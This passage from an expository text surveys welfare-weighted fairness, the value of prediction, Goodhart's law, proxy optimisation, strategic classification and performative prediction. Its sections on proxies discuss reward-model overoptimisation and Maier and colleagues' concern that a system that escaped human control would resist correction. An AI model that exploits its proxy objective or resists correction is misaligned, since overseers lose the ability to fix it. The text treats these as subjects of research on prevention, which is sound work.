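Hu and Chen prove that training can produce results like this. They treat a positive decision, such as a loan approval, as a benefit, and measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who receive it. Their model is a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between approvals and refusals. The developer minimises the model's loss while keeping a measure of disparity below a limit, ε. Because approval rates are difficult to constrain directly, this measure is a substitute, the covariance between group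 membership and a person's position relative to the boundary.

The researchers then lower ε and track each person's decision. The result applies only when the constraint is *binding*, meaning the model would fit the data better without it. A slight tightening makes the fit worse but changes nobody's decision, so it harms the developer without benefiting either group.

As the limit tightens further, the model eventually changes its decision about someone. This harms one group without helping the other when the model starts to refuse a person it had approved, whether rightly or wrongly. A run of such changes can leave both groups worse off. Hu and Chen tested this on Adult, a standard dataset about incomes, with men and women as the groups. Each group's welfare sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the limit tightened, and a looser limit dominated some of the stricter ones.

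The proof shows that closer parity can reduce welfare, but not how often it does. It also depends on the number of approvals being able to fall, whereas the school's tutoring places are fixed at 20. The measure of welfare matters too, because Hu and Chen count every refusal as a loss, even for a borrower who would have defaulted.

Parity between groups can also coexist with severe inequality within them. If each group contains one person at 16 and one at 1, both groups average 8.5 and the gap is zero. A welfare function with α = 1 would rank this outcome below one with everyone at 7, because it is calculated from individuals' levels regardless of group.

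Kasy and Abebe raised a wider objection in 2021. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) summarises them as arguing that algorithms that aim at fairness among people of equal "merit" can reinforce existing inequalities when the decision-maker's own objective defines merit. For example, a bank that defines merit as the ability to repay could treat equally creditworthy applicants identically while lending mostly to people who already have money.

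Kasy and Abebe propose asking how an algorithm affects inequality. They also ask about power, meaning both who gets to decide and whose welfare would have to count most for the decisions to make sense. For example, the bank's lending might be the best policy only if its shareholders' interests outweighed everyone else's. On this view, the bank's power to set the objective needs a justification as much as its treatment of applicants does.

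### Recovering the weights behind a policy

Researchers can estimate whose welfare a policy favours even if nobody has written down a welfare function. Hu and Chen prove that any set of decisions is optimal for some set of weights on individuals. If a planner has divided a budget optimally, each person's weight is inversely proportional to what that person would gain from a slightly larger share. Someone who would gain half as much as another person therefore has twice the weight.

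Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, apply this kind of reasoning to PROGRESA, a large Mexican anti-poverty programme that gave families cash. They model a household's priority as:

priority = w × (b₁Δv₁ + b₂Δv₂ + b₃Δv₃ + a) + error

The three Δv terms are the programme's effects on the household's consumption, its children's health and their school attendance. The b terms are the values placed on those effects, and a is the value of giving the household the transfer regardless of its effects. The welfare weight w depends on characteristics such as income and family size. The error covers mistakes in the allocation and in the estimates.

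The researchers first estimate how much each type of household benefits, then search for the values of w, b and a that make the programme's actual ranking most likely. The estimates are essential because a household can rank first by benefiting more, even if it has a lower weight. Suppose an indigenous household would gain 10 from the transfer and another household would gain 5, and the programme puts the indigenous household first. If a is zero, we can infer only that the indigenous household's weight is more than half the other's. It could be 0.6 against the other's 1, for example. Comparing many households narrows the range of possible weights.

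PROGRESA was more likely to include indigenous households, but they also benefited much more from it. Björkegren and colleagues find that the ranking did not give their welfare a higher weight, as favouritism or redress would, and if anything was consistent with a lower one. It was consistent with extra weight for poorer, larger and less educated households, which is broadly what Mexican residents favoured when the researchers surveyed them in 2023. The implied values for consumption, health and schooling differed from the households' own, which suggests that the policy was paternalistic. The survey respondents also leaned towards paternalism.

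The researchers also calculated which households the programme should have prioritised under other values. These were richer households if policymakers cared only about school attendance, and indigenous households if they cared only about consumption. When people debate who deserves the money, they can therefore end up debating which results matter.

The recovered weights rest on strong assumptions. The full method needs at least one characteristic that affects how much a household benefits but that the policy has no reason to value in itself. Distance from a school might be an example, though someone could argue that remote families deserve priority anyway. Systematic mistakes can also distort the weights. If officials wrongly believed that large families would benefit most, their ranking would look like a preference for large families. The weights describe values that fit the decisions,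 but officials may have had other reasons.

The estimated weights also depend on how the researchers assume the benefit of extra money varies with income. If an extra peso does more for a poor household than for a rich one, but the researchers assume the same benefit for both, their weights will combine this difference with any special concern for the poor. The α formula has the same ambiguity. Adding up the logarithms of people's incomes could mean that extra money benefits the rich less and everyone's well-being counts equally, or that well-being rises in proportion to income and the well-being of the worst off counts for more.

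### Better prediction or more places

An agency that wants to help the worst off can spend money on a better model or on seeing more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two. Let β be the share of the population that the agency wants to find, such as the poorest fifth, and c the share that it can afford to screen. The value of the system is the share of the target group that it screens:

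V = Pr(screened | among the worst-off share β)

They measure the quality of the predictions by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. The *prediction-access ratio* is the increase in V from a given increase in c, divided by the increase in V from an equal increase in R². When the ratio is 2, extra capacity is the better purchase if it costs less than twice as much as an equal increase in R².

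Suppose the agency wants to find the worst-off 20 per cent of the population, can screen 20 per cent, and has a model with an R² of 0.25. If outcomes and errors follow bell curves, the paper's formula implies the agency will find about 44 per cent of the target group. Increasing R² to 0.45 would raise this share to about 54 per cent, whereas screening 40 per cent of the population would raise it to about 69 per cent. The prediction-access ratio is roughly 2.4.

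Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that small improvements in prediction are most valuable when the agency starts with almost no ability to predict, or when its predictions are nearly perfect and it can screen exactly as many people as it wants to find. Between those extremes, expanding screening capacity is usually more valuable. When R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is 3 to 50 per cent of the population, and capacity is no larger than the target group, a small increase in capacity does at least as much good as an equal increase in R². The advantage of adding capacity becomes very large when capacity is tiny.

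They then tested these conclusions on German administrative records covering 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 periods of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. Their model predicted how long each person would remain out of work with an R² of 0.15, which is typical for social outcomes. About 15 per cent of the periods lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Screening 10 per cent of jobseekers found 28 per cent of the long-term cases, and screening 25 per cent found 56 per cent. An office would need capacity to screen as many people as there are in the worst-off group, plus another 25 per cent of all jobseekers, to find three-quarters of that group.

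Adding 10 points to capacity helped more than adding 10 points to R² over a wide range of starting points. But an office that had been choosing people at random would gain more from a basic model than from extra capacity once it could screen about a tenth of jobseekers. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1 to 8 per cent fewer of the target group than the complex model. Caseworkers could explain the tree to jobseekers, and the office could spend the savings on seeing more of them.

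The study assumes that screening someone unnecessarily does no harm. This is reasonable for an offer of job advice but would be wrong for Amsterdam's welfare investigations, where more screening would put more innocent people under suspicion. The study also counts the people an agency finds without estimating how much it helps them. Björkegren and colleagues cite research by Haushofer and colleagues on a Kenyan cash transfer, which suggests that the people who benefit most are not always the poorest.

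### Comparing one person's well-being with another's

A welfare function needs numbers that are comparable between people, but well-being has no agreed unit. Suppose the scale had started 20 points lower, so that the options in the α example became (36, 21) and (27, 27). With α = 1, the first option would now be better, although nothing about the two people has changed. A simple sum would still prefer the first option, as before, because the shift adds 40 to both totals.

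Like any weighted sum, the simple sum depends on the units, so a person who scores their well-being out of 100 will outweigh one who scores it out of 10. With α = 1, the rule sums the logarithms of well-being. Multiplying one person's scores by a constant then doesn't change the ranking of the options, because it adds the same amount to that person's logarithm under every option. The choice of α therefore also determines which measurement errors can reverse the decision.

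Hu and Chen think governments can justifiably make these comparisons when they distribute resources. Tax and benefit rules already imply that a pound matters more to some people than to others. A private company has less authority to decide whose well-being counts for more, and it may know little about how its decisions affect people after they leave its records.

### Rights that a welfare sum can override

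Maximising total welfare can also justify treating one person very badly. Suppose everyone has a well-being of 10, and a city can raise it to 11 for most people by denying one person a fair hearing, which reduces that person's well-being to 1. With α = 0, the change increases total welfare if at least ten others gain. With α = 1 it takes 25 people, and with α = 2 it takes 100. A higher α increases the number of people who must gain, but for any finite α, enough small gains outweigh the loss.

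The Rawlsian rule would forbid the change however many people gained. But it would also forbid lowering the worst-off person's well-being from 10 to 9.9 to save a thousand others from serious illness, as long as the illness would still leave them above 9.9. Most people would find that too strict.

The usual way to protect a right is to make it a constraint. The city could require a hearing in every case and maximise welfare among the policies that provide one. Wang and colleagues' demand for proper appeals fits this approach, since people wrongly refused a benefit have a claim to be heard even if the appeals process costs more than it recovers. Someone still has to decide which interests deserve this protection, because if every interest became a constraint, there might be no policy that met them all.

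### Measured welfare as a proxy

Each study here uses a stand-in for well-being. Hu and Chen count approvals, Björkegren and colleagues use consumption, health and school attendance, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues use days out of work. A jobseeker who takes a badly paid job after two months does better on the last measure than one who finds a good job after five. School attendance can rise without children learning more. A welfare function that adds up these measures would include their errors in its total, even if α were carefully chosen.

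Estimating effects is also slower than predicting outcomes. Wang and colleagues point out that a lender might wait years to learn whether borrowers repay, and would need an experiment to learn what effect its decisions had. The lender could instead measure repayments in the first six months, but then a loan that ruins the borrower in its second year would count as a success.

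## When pushing a proxy harder makes the true goal worse

A lender that judges loans by their first six months of repayments will probably choose better loans than one that guesses. But if it tests thousands of possible terms and keeps those with the best six-month figures, it may settle on terms that collect money quickly and ruin borrowers later. *Proxy failure* occurs when raising the proxy lowers the true goal. Several research groups have tried to work out mathematically when this happens.

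### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing scores that are too high by chance | A basketball team that picks players by height alone gets some tall people who play badly |
| Extremal | The proxy and the goal are related differently at extreme values | A formula for wind speed at different heights, fitted near the ground, fails above the lowest layer of the atmosphere |
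| Causal | An intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal | A teacher who alters pupils' marks teaches them nothing |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | The British in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems in AI. The paper describes regressional failure as the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' theorem shows how far to discount a high score. Discounting gives the team realistic expectations, but it only changes the ranking if some players' scores are more reliable than others'.

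Extremal failure is harder to foresee because the evidence comes from ordinary cases. A curve can look straight over the measured range, or the underlying process can change beyond it.

Causal failure can happen even when the proxy and the goal are strongly correlated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that scores written answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so the model may learn to reward length. A system trained on its scores would then write longer answers that are no better. The cobra breeders deliberately exploited the reward, but the other three mechanisms can operate when nobody is trying to cheat.

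This classification explains how a proxy and a goal come apart. It does not settle whether the goal then falls or merely stops improving.

### Draining whatever the proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with limited resources. A person wants more of several features of this world but gives a machine an objective function that includes only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine's search settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level in that state.

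To prove this, suppose the search had finished with an omitted feature still above its minimum. The machine could lower that feature slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the search could not have finished.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), gives an example that is small enough to work by hand. Let x be the amount of happiness in the world and y the amount of beauty. True value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit the world to states where

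2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The table follows one possible search that starts with 3 of each.

| Step | x (the proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Raise x until resources run out | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Cut y to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Cut y to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Cut y to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

True value rises at first because the world has unused resources. After that, each gain in happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last. At (4, 2), a small increase in x requires a cut in y four times as large. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each feature and a value of 6.64.

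If the world starts at (2, 2), the same search raises true value from 4 to 6 and then lowers it to 4.25. The people in this world would have gained more if the search had stopped sooner, but they still end up slightly better off than they began.

### Conditions that guarantee harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a condition, based on *compactness*, under which any incomplete proxy would eventually do harm. A set of states is compact if it includes its boundary and does not extend without limit in any direction. The condition is that, for any level of value, the states that are within the resource limit and at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually exceed the resource limit or reach states worse than that level. The condition ignores the lower limits on the features.

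If the condition holds and some omitted feature can fall far enough, optimising the proxy can push true value below any given level. Suppose beauty in Neth's example could fall to −10. The machine would lower it that far to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and true value would end at about −5.7.

Neth objects that the condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it does not guarantee harm when the lower limits are fixed. His example satisfies compactness, but the search from (2, 2) ends in a gain because beauty cannot fall below zero.

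The condition is too strong because it excludes every value function that has a lower bound. Suppose value is 1/(1 + e^(−(x+y))). This function ranks the states exactly as x + y does, and a search from (3, 3) still makes the world worse. But the condition fails because value never falls below 0.

Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
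- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start.

Minimal Balance implies that a machine that fully optimises the proxy will miss the best state. This condition holds in the example wherever the search begins, because the best state contains 3.32 of beauty. Actual Balance implies that full optimisation leaves the world worse than it was. Actual Balance holds when starting from (3, 3), where the value is 6, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails when starting from (2, 2), where the value is only 4.

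These conditions also require less precise measurements of value. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank against the starting point.

Given the theorem about omitted features, assuming Actual Balance is close to assuming the conclusion. It is still useful because people can investigate it for a particular proxy, by asking whether they would be worse off than they are now if an omitted feature fell to its minimum, however much they gained elsewhere. Neth considers a university department that maximises its number of publications. He argues that if its papers became as insignificant as possible, no increase in their number would make up for it. The answer might be different for a feature that matters less.

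The model can also be used to decide whether better measurement is worthwhile. Optimising true value in the example would give 6.64, while optimising the proxy gives 4.25. Measuring beauty and including it in the objective is therefore worthwhile if doing so uses up less than about 2.4 units of value.

### Large errors at the top of the ranking

A proxy can include everything that matters and still fail because it contains errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

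M = G + ξ

where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. They study what happens to G when someone selects only the options with the highest M. The answer depends on the *tails* of the two distributions, meaning how common their extreme values are.

Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and error, which are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, the top 10 per cent of scorers are 1.24 standard deviations above the mean in true quality. This rises to 1.88 for the top 1 per cent and 2.38 for the top 0.1 per cent. The scores overstate the top scorers' quality on average, but stricter selection still finds better candidates.

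Now suppose very large errors are more common. In an invented school district, 10,000 pupils apply for tutoring. Half would gain 10 points from it and half would gain nothing. The district predicts each pupil's gain correctly, except for a random 1 per cent of pupils, whose faulty files add between 100 and 1,000 points to the prediction.

| Pupils selected | Pupils with faulty files | Average true gain |
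|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 100 | 5 |
| Top 5,000 | 100 | 9.9 |
| Top 500 | 100 | 9 |
| Top 100 | 100 | 5 |

Choosing the top half works very well, but choosing the top 100 is no better than a lottery because every pupil in that group has a faulty file. Someone would notice a predicted gain of 500 points, but real errors may look more plausible.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for several standard distributions. Extreme values are more common under an exponential distribution than under a bell curve, and even more common under a *power law*. The table assumes that the error is independent of the goal.

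| True goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The goal keeps rising, but by less than the measure |
| Limited range | Exponential | The goal rises and then levels off |
| Limited range | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average for all candidates |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The measure remains an excellent guide |
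| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Among the top scorers, a higher measure eventually goes with a lower goal |

They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further selection is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. As a rough guide for errors with thick tails, they suggest that selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. This limit is about half the candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and 14 per cent at 0.99. Lowering it to 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

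This limit can be far too cautious. In one of the paper's examples, where the goal also followed a power law, keeping to the limit would have meant selecting no fewer than one candidate in 256, but strong Goodhart's law appeared only when selection reached about one in four million.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In their first case, both follow bell curves and may be correlated, and the goal varies more than the error. Stricter selection on the proxy then raises the goal without limit, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero. They call this *benign* Goodhart's law. A developer who sees the correlation weaken should therefore check the goal itself before concluding that the proxy has become harmful.

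They also construct a case in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest, as when a company with false accounts reports the highest profits. Selecting for high values of the measure then drives the goal to its minimum. In this case, the goal falls faster when the error has a thinner tail, so predicting the effect requires knowing how the error and the goal are related, as well as the tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that such a relationship can make the goal fall without limit, even if the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

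These theorems are about assumed distributions. To apply them, a developer would need to know how often very large errors occur, but a sample of ordinary cases may contain none. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that such errors are especially likely in systems that change their own surroundings. They simulated 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm, using a measure that underestimated how much past recommendations shape a user's tastes. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They do not regard this as compelling evidence that the same happens in practice.

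### Tests in small simulated worlds

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, provide early evidence on how often the true reward falls during training on a proxy. They built many small artificial worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, and gave each a random true reward. They blended this with a second random reward to make a series of proxies, each less like the true reward than the last. For each proxy, they optimised a policy (a rule for choosing actions) under increasing pressure. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

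They explain the fall geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward function to a direction. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, both rewards rise at first. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it can only slide along that face, which may lower the true reward. In Neth's example, true value similarly rose until the world ran out of resources, then fell along the boundary.

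This account also explains why a fall is more likely when the proxy is less like the true reward and when training lasts longer. But the 19.3 per cent figure depends on the researchers' choice of worlds and proxies. It is not an estimate for systems in use, because the researchers used random rewards, whereas a developer would try to design a good one. Other researchers have found a similar rise and fall when training language models on predicted human ratings.

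### Proxies that stay useful

This does not mean that optimising a proxy usually does harm. The theorem about omitted features describes where an unlimited search ends, but not how soon the harm begins, and most searches are limited. A school that chooses 20 pupils from 100 can make a poor choice, but it cannot sacrifice everything else good in their lives to raise their test scores. In about four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the true reward never fell as optimisation pressure increased.

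An incomplete proxy can even lead to the best possible result. In another of Neth's examples, the true value is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and limited resources mean that x + y ≤ 5. A unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x and uses the same resources, so putting everything into y maximises both the proxy and the true value.

Neth nevertheless argues that using a fixed metric to decide how to do the most good, as in cost-benefit analysis, is often self-defeating in the long run. He accepts that it can improve things in the short run, and for many decisions the short run may be all that matters. A charity that spends £1 million on the medicines that save the most years of life per pound comes nowhere near leaving society with nothing for anything else. His concern is more pressing for AI, because developers optimise far harder and may deploy one system worldwide.

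### Changing the proxy or adding others

One remedy is to change the proxy as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the value people gain from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness, so the overseer should switch the proxy from x to y.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that the world can reach its best state if the overseer keeps updating the proxy to include the most and least sensitive features, while the machine holds all other features constant. Guaranteeing only steady improvement still requires the machine to waste no resources, change the world slowly enough for people to react, and let them alter its objective.

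Neth points out that an overseer who could measure every feature's sensitivity would hardly need a proxy, but he still thinks people should revise their proxies when they discover a fault. On this view, it can be fair for critics to reject a test of intelligence after an AI system passes it, because the result may have revealed something the test left out.

Using several proxies requires less knowledge of the true goal, but it does require knowing how the proxies fail. Suppose the school district makes a second prediction from separate files, which also have faults in a random 1 per cent of cases. It then ranks each pupil by the lower of the two predictions. Only about one pupil in 10,000 will have faults in both, so the top 100 pupils will gain almost 10 points on average, instead of 5. Averaging the two predictions would not help, because a fault of several hundred points would still put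 a pupil at the top. A second prediction made from the same files would not help either, because it would have the same faults.

Several proxies can also share an omission. If none of them includes beauty, optimising them all will still drive it to zero.

### Staying close to what already works

Another approach limits how far the system can move from a situation that people understand. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a machine cannot cause proxy failure in their model if it leaves every omitted feature unchanged. With beauty held at its starting level, a machine starting from (3, 3) would raise true value to 6.58, close to the best possible, and one starting from (2, 2) would raise it to 6. But someone has to specify what counts as a change in beauty, and in practice there may be many omitted features that nobody has written down.

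A developer can instead penalise departures from a trusted policy, such as the way experienced staff already make decisions. The system then maximises

proxy score − λ × distance from the trusted policy

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a natural response to proxies that are merely correlated with the goal, for which Neth cites Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2025). People observed the correlation under ordinary behaviour, and it may disappear under strong optimisation. *Embedded Agency* similarly notes that typical outputs avoid extremal failure.

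The developer needs a policy that deserves trust and a measure of distance that detects harmful changes. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely two policies are to take each action. Majka and El-Mhamdi report an earlier proof that a penalty based on KL divergence can fail when the errors in the proxy have thick tails. Suppose the proxy mistakenly gives one useless action a score of 1 million. A system that takes this action once in every 1,000 decisions raises its average score by about 1,000. It still behaves almost exactly like the trusted policy, so the penalty is small, but the true goal has not improved. A larger λ would discourage this behaviour, but it would also discourage real improvements.

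### Stopping in time

In the search from (3, 3), stopping when resources ran out would have captured almost all of the possible gain. Neth suggests optimising the best available proxy until things start to get worse, then stopping and looking for a better one. This only requires judging whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard because the damage may appear years later. Things may also get worse for reasons unrelated to the system, in which case stopping would lose a benefit. The approach also requires that someone be able to switch the system off.

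Karwowski and colleagues offer a rule that does not require anyone to observe the true reward during training. The developer sets a maximum angle, θ, between the proxy and the true reward, and training stops when

increase in proxy reward ÷ change in policy < sin θ × steepest possible rate of increase

If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when progress falls below half the steepest rate. Slow progress means the policy is moving mostly sideways relative to the proxy, which could lead it away from the true reward.

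The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it often stopped training too soon. The average loss of reward ranged from 10 to 44 per cent, depending on the type and size of the world. The guarantee also no longer holds if the true angle is larger than θ. Developers might estimate the angle by asking experts to judge a sample of the system's behaviour. This is expensive, but the experts need not judge every decision.

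In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose limiting the capability of very capable systems that pursue a fixed objective based only on outcomes. They argue that random behaviour is fairly safe because causing a catastrophe takes skill. An incompetent coding agent at an electricity company, for example, would struggle to get even one change accepted. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable results, but a developer cannot work out that amount from the proof that it exists.

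Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They consider strong Goodhart's law the plausible default, since the gap between a proxy and what its developers intended is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. The theorems about tails do not establish this, because not knowing how thick the tails are is not evidence that they are thick. The argument works better as a case for precaution. A developer can recover from a bad grid-world policy by returning to an earlier version, but Maier and colleagues expect a system that has escaped human control to resist correction. If so, developers could not find the breaking point by passing it and then turning back.

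## How people and institutions respond to being scored

Unlike a simulated grid, a school test measures people, who can learn how it works and change what they do. Some try to exploit the score, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. A score can also change people's behaviour or prospects when nobody intends to cheat.

### Essays, teachers and hospitals

Thomas and Uminsky reported in 2020 that at least 22 American states were using software to grade essays. The software relies mainly on features that a computer can check, such as sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and subject-verb agreement. It cannot assess creativity. It therefore gives good marks to computer-generated gibberish with plenty of sophisticated words.

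Thomas and Uminsky also cite a study by Ramineni and Williamson, in which the software gave essays by students from mainland China higher marks than expert readers did. The essays scored well for length and sophisticated vocabulary, and Thomas and Uminsky suggest that the students may have memorised passages in advance. Another possible explanation is that the software overrates long, formal writing, even by students who weren't trying to exploit it. The gibberish essays show that someone could cheat the software, but not how many students do.

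Some teachers are judged by *value-added* scores, which compare pupils' test results with those a model predicts from their earlier scores and attribute the difference to the teacher. As American schools came to judge teachers mainly by test scores, some teachers and principals altered pupils' results. Thomas and Uminsky list scandals in six states.

An honest teacher can get a low score because a colleague cheated. Suppose a class should have averaged 50 last year, but its teacher cheated to raise the average to 60. The model then predicts an average of 64 this year. The pupils learn a good deal and reach 55, so their new teacher gets a score of −9. Thomas and Uminsky cite a 2012 press report on the firing of teachers described as "creative and motivating". This evidence is anecdotal and does not establish how many dismissals result from someone else's cheating. Even without cheating, such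 scores can swing implausibly from one year to the next, as one New York teacher's did.

Institutions respond to targets too. Thomas and Uminsky draw on Bevan and Hood's study of English hospitals in the 2000s, when the government set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled planned operations to free staff for the emergency department, which may have shortened waits there to the detriment of other patients. Some kept patients queuing in ambulances. Some put stretchers in hallways and called them beds, which changed only the records. According to official figures, hospitals saw 90 per cent of patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had waited less than that.

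### When it pays to change a feature

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this kind of behaviour as a game with two moves. An institution publishes a rule for accepting people. Each person then decides whether to change their features from x to y, at a cost of c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 to them and rejection −1, so they make the change if it gets them accepted and costs less than 2. The institution wants to accept the people who qualified on their original features.

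One example is the number of books in a child's home, which is highly correlated with success at school. Suppose a selective school wants children from homes with more than 100 books. A place is worth £400 to every family, and a second-hand book costs £2. If the school requires at least 101 books, a family with none can qualify for £202, so every family will qualify. If it requires 300 books instead, a family with 100 would have to spend £400 and would gain nothing, while a family with 101 will spend £398 to qualify. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, but many of their parents have to buy books they don't need.

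Hardt and colleagues prove that an institution can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, as they do for books. For costs in general, even finding a good approximation is computationally intractable. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of what it would cost spammers to disguise their messages. The method beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming.

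Institutions often prefer to keep the rule secret, as credit-scoring companies do. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable, because information leaks and outsiders can work out a rule from the decisions it produces. Secrecy also favours people with good contacts. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) mentions self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

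### Gaming and real improvement

Hardt and colleagues define gaming as using methods that break no rules but give someone an unintended advantage. Their model does not account for people who improve, however. It evaluates everyone by their original features, so a child who learns from newly bought books counts the same as one who leaves them in the attic.

People improve, rather than game the score, when changing a measured feature also causes a change in the construct the score is meant to measure. Paying off a debt makes a borrower a safer customer. Opening several credit lines to raise a score probably does not, although Milli and colleagues note that even creditworthy Americans routinely do this.

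A designer can try to make real improvement the easiest way to pass. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) points to research on rules that encourage people to invest effort effectively. The school could ask each child to discuss a book, for instance, since the easiest way to prepare is to read it. Interviews take more time than counting books, and some parents would pay for coaching, but the coaching might still teach the child something.

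### Who pays for the defences

Raising the bar to 300 books protects the school's accuracy at the families' expense. Milli and colleagues call this expense the *social burden* and define it as the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to pay to get it:

social burden = E[lowest cost of being accepted | the person deserves acceptance]

A deserving family with 150 books faces no cost under the original rule and £300 under the new one. Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever larger improvements cost more. If an institution makes its decisions more accurate than they would be under the best rule for a world without gaming, it also increases the social burden.

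The burden can fall unequally in two ways. First, changing features may cost one group more than another. Suppose books cost £4 in rural areas. A rural family with 150 books would need to spend £600 for a place worth £400, so it gives up, while an urban family with the same number of books spends £300 and gets in. Under the original rule, neither would have paid anything.

The other possibility is that raising a score is equally hard for everyone, but the deserving members of one group start with lower scores. In 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than White borrowers who repaid theirs, so a higher threshold would require the Black borrowers to gain more points. The researchers assumed that every point is equally hard to gain and did not measure the difficulty. Their data therefore support the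 claim about who starts lower, but can't be used to determine how large the burden is.

They recommend weighing the burden against accuracy and often choosing a threshold between the two extremes. After a disaster, for example, an aid agency should not make victims go to great trouble to prove their need, but false claims would use up money meant for them. The model does not account for such limited resources, because it sets no limit on how many people the institution can accept. When places are scarce, people who game a lenient rule take places from those who deserve them, so a weak defence can harm disadvantaged groups as well.

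### Predictions that change their own outcome

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts even if nobody tries to influence a score. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such a prediction *performative*. Some are self-fulfilling. For example, a lender charges borrowers more because it predicts they are likely to default, and the higher charges push them into default. Other predictions defeat themselves, as when an app predicts that a road will be clear and drivers switch to it, causing a jam.

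Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining the model. Suppose that the percentage of a bank's customers who default is

10 + ½ × predicted percentage

because the bank raises its interest rates when it expects more defaults. It starts with no prediction, and each year it predicts whatever happened the year before.

| Year | Prediction | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10% |
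| 2 | 10% | 15% |
| 3 | 15% | 17.5% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

The process settles where the prediction equals the outcome. If p is the prediction, then p = 10 + p/2, which gives p = 20. An auditor would find that the bank's forecasts matched its records, even though half of the defaults would not have happened without the forecasts. The model's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the outcome is good.

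Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces would not change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it generates never contradict it.

Retraining does not always settle. If the outcome is a + b × prediction, the prediction settles at a/(1 − b) as long as b is between −1 and 1. If b were 1 in the bank's case, the predicted percentage would rise by 10 points every year until the formula broke down. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining a model with many parameters converges if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data.

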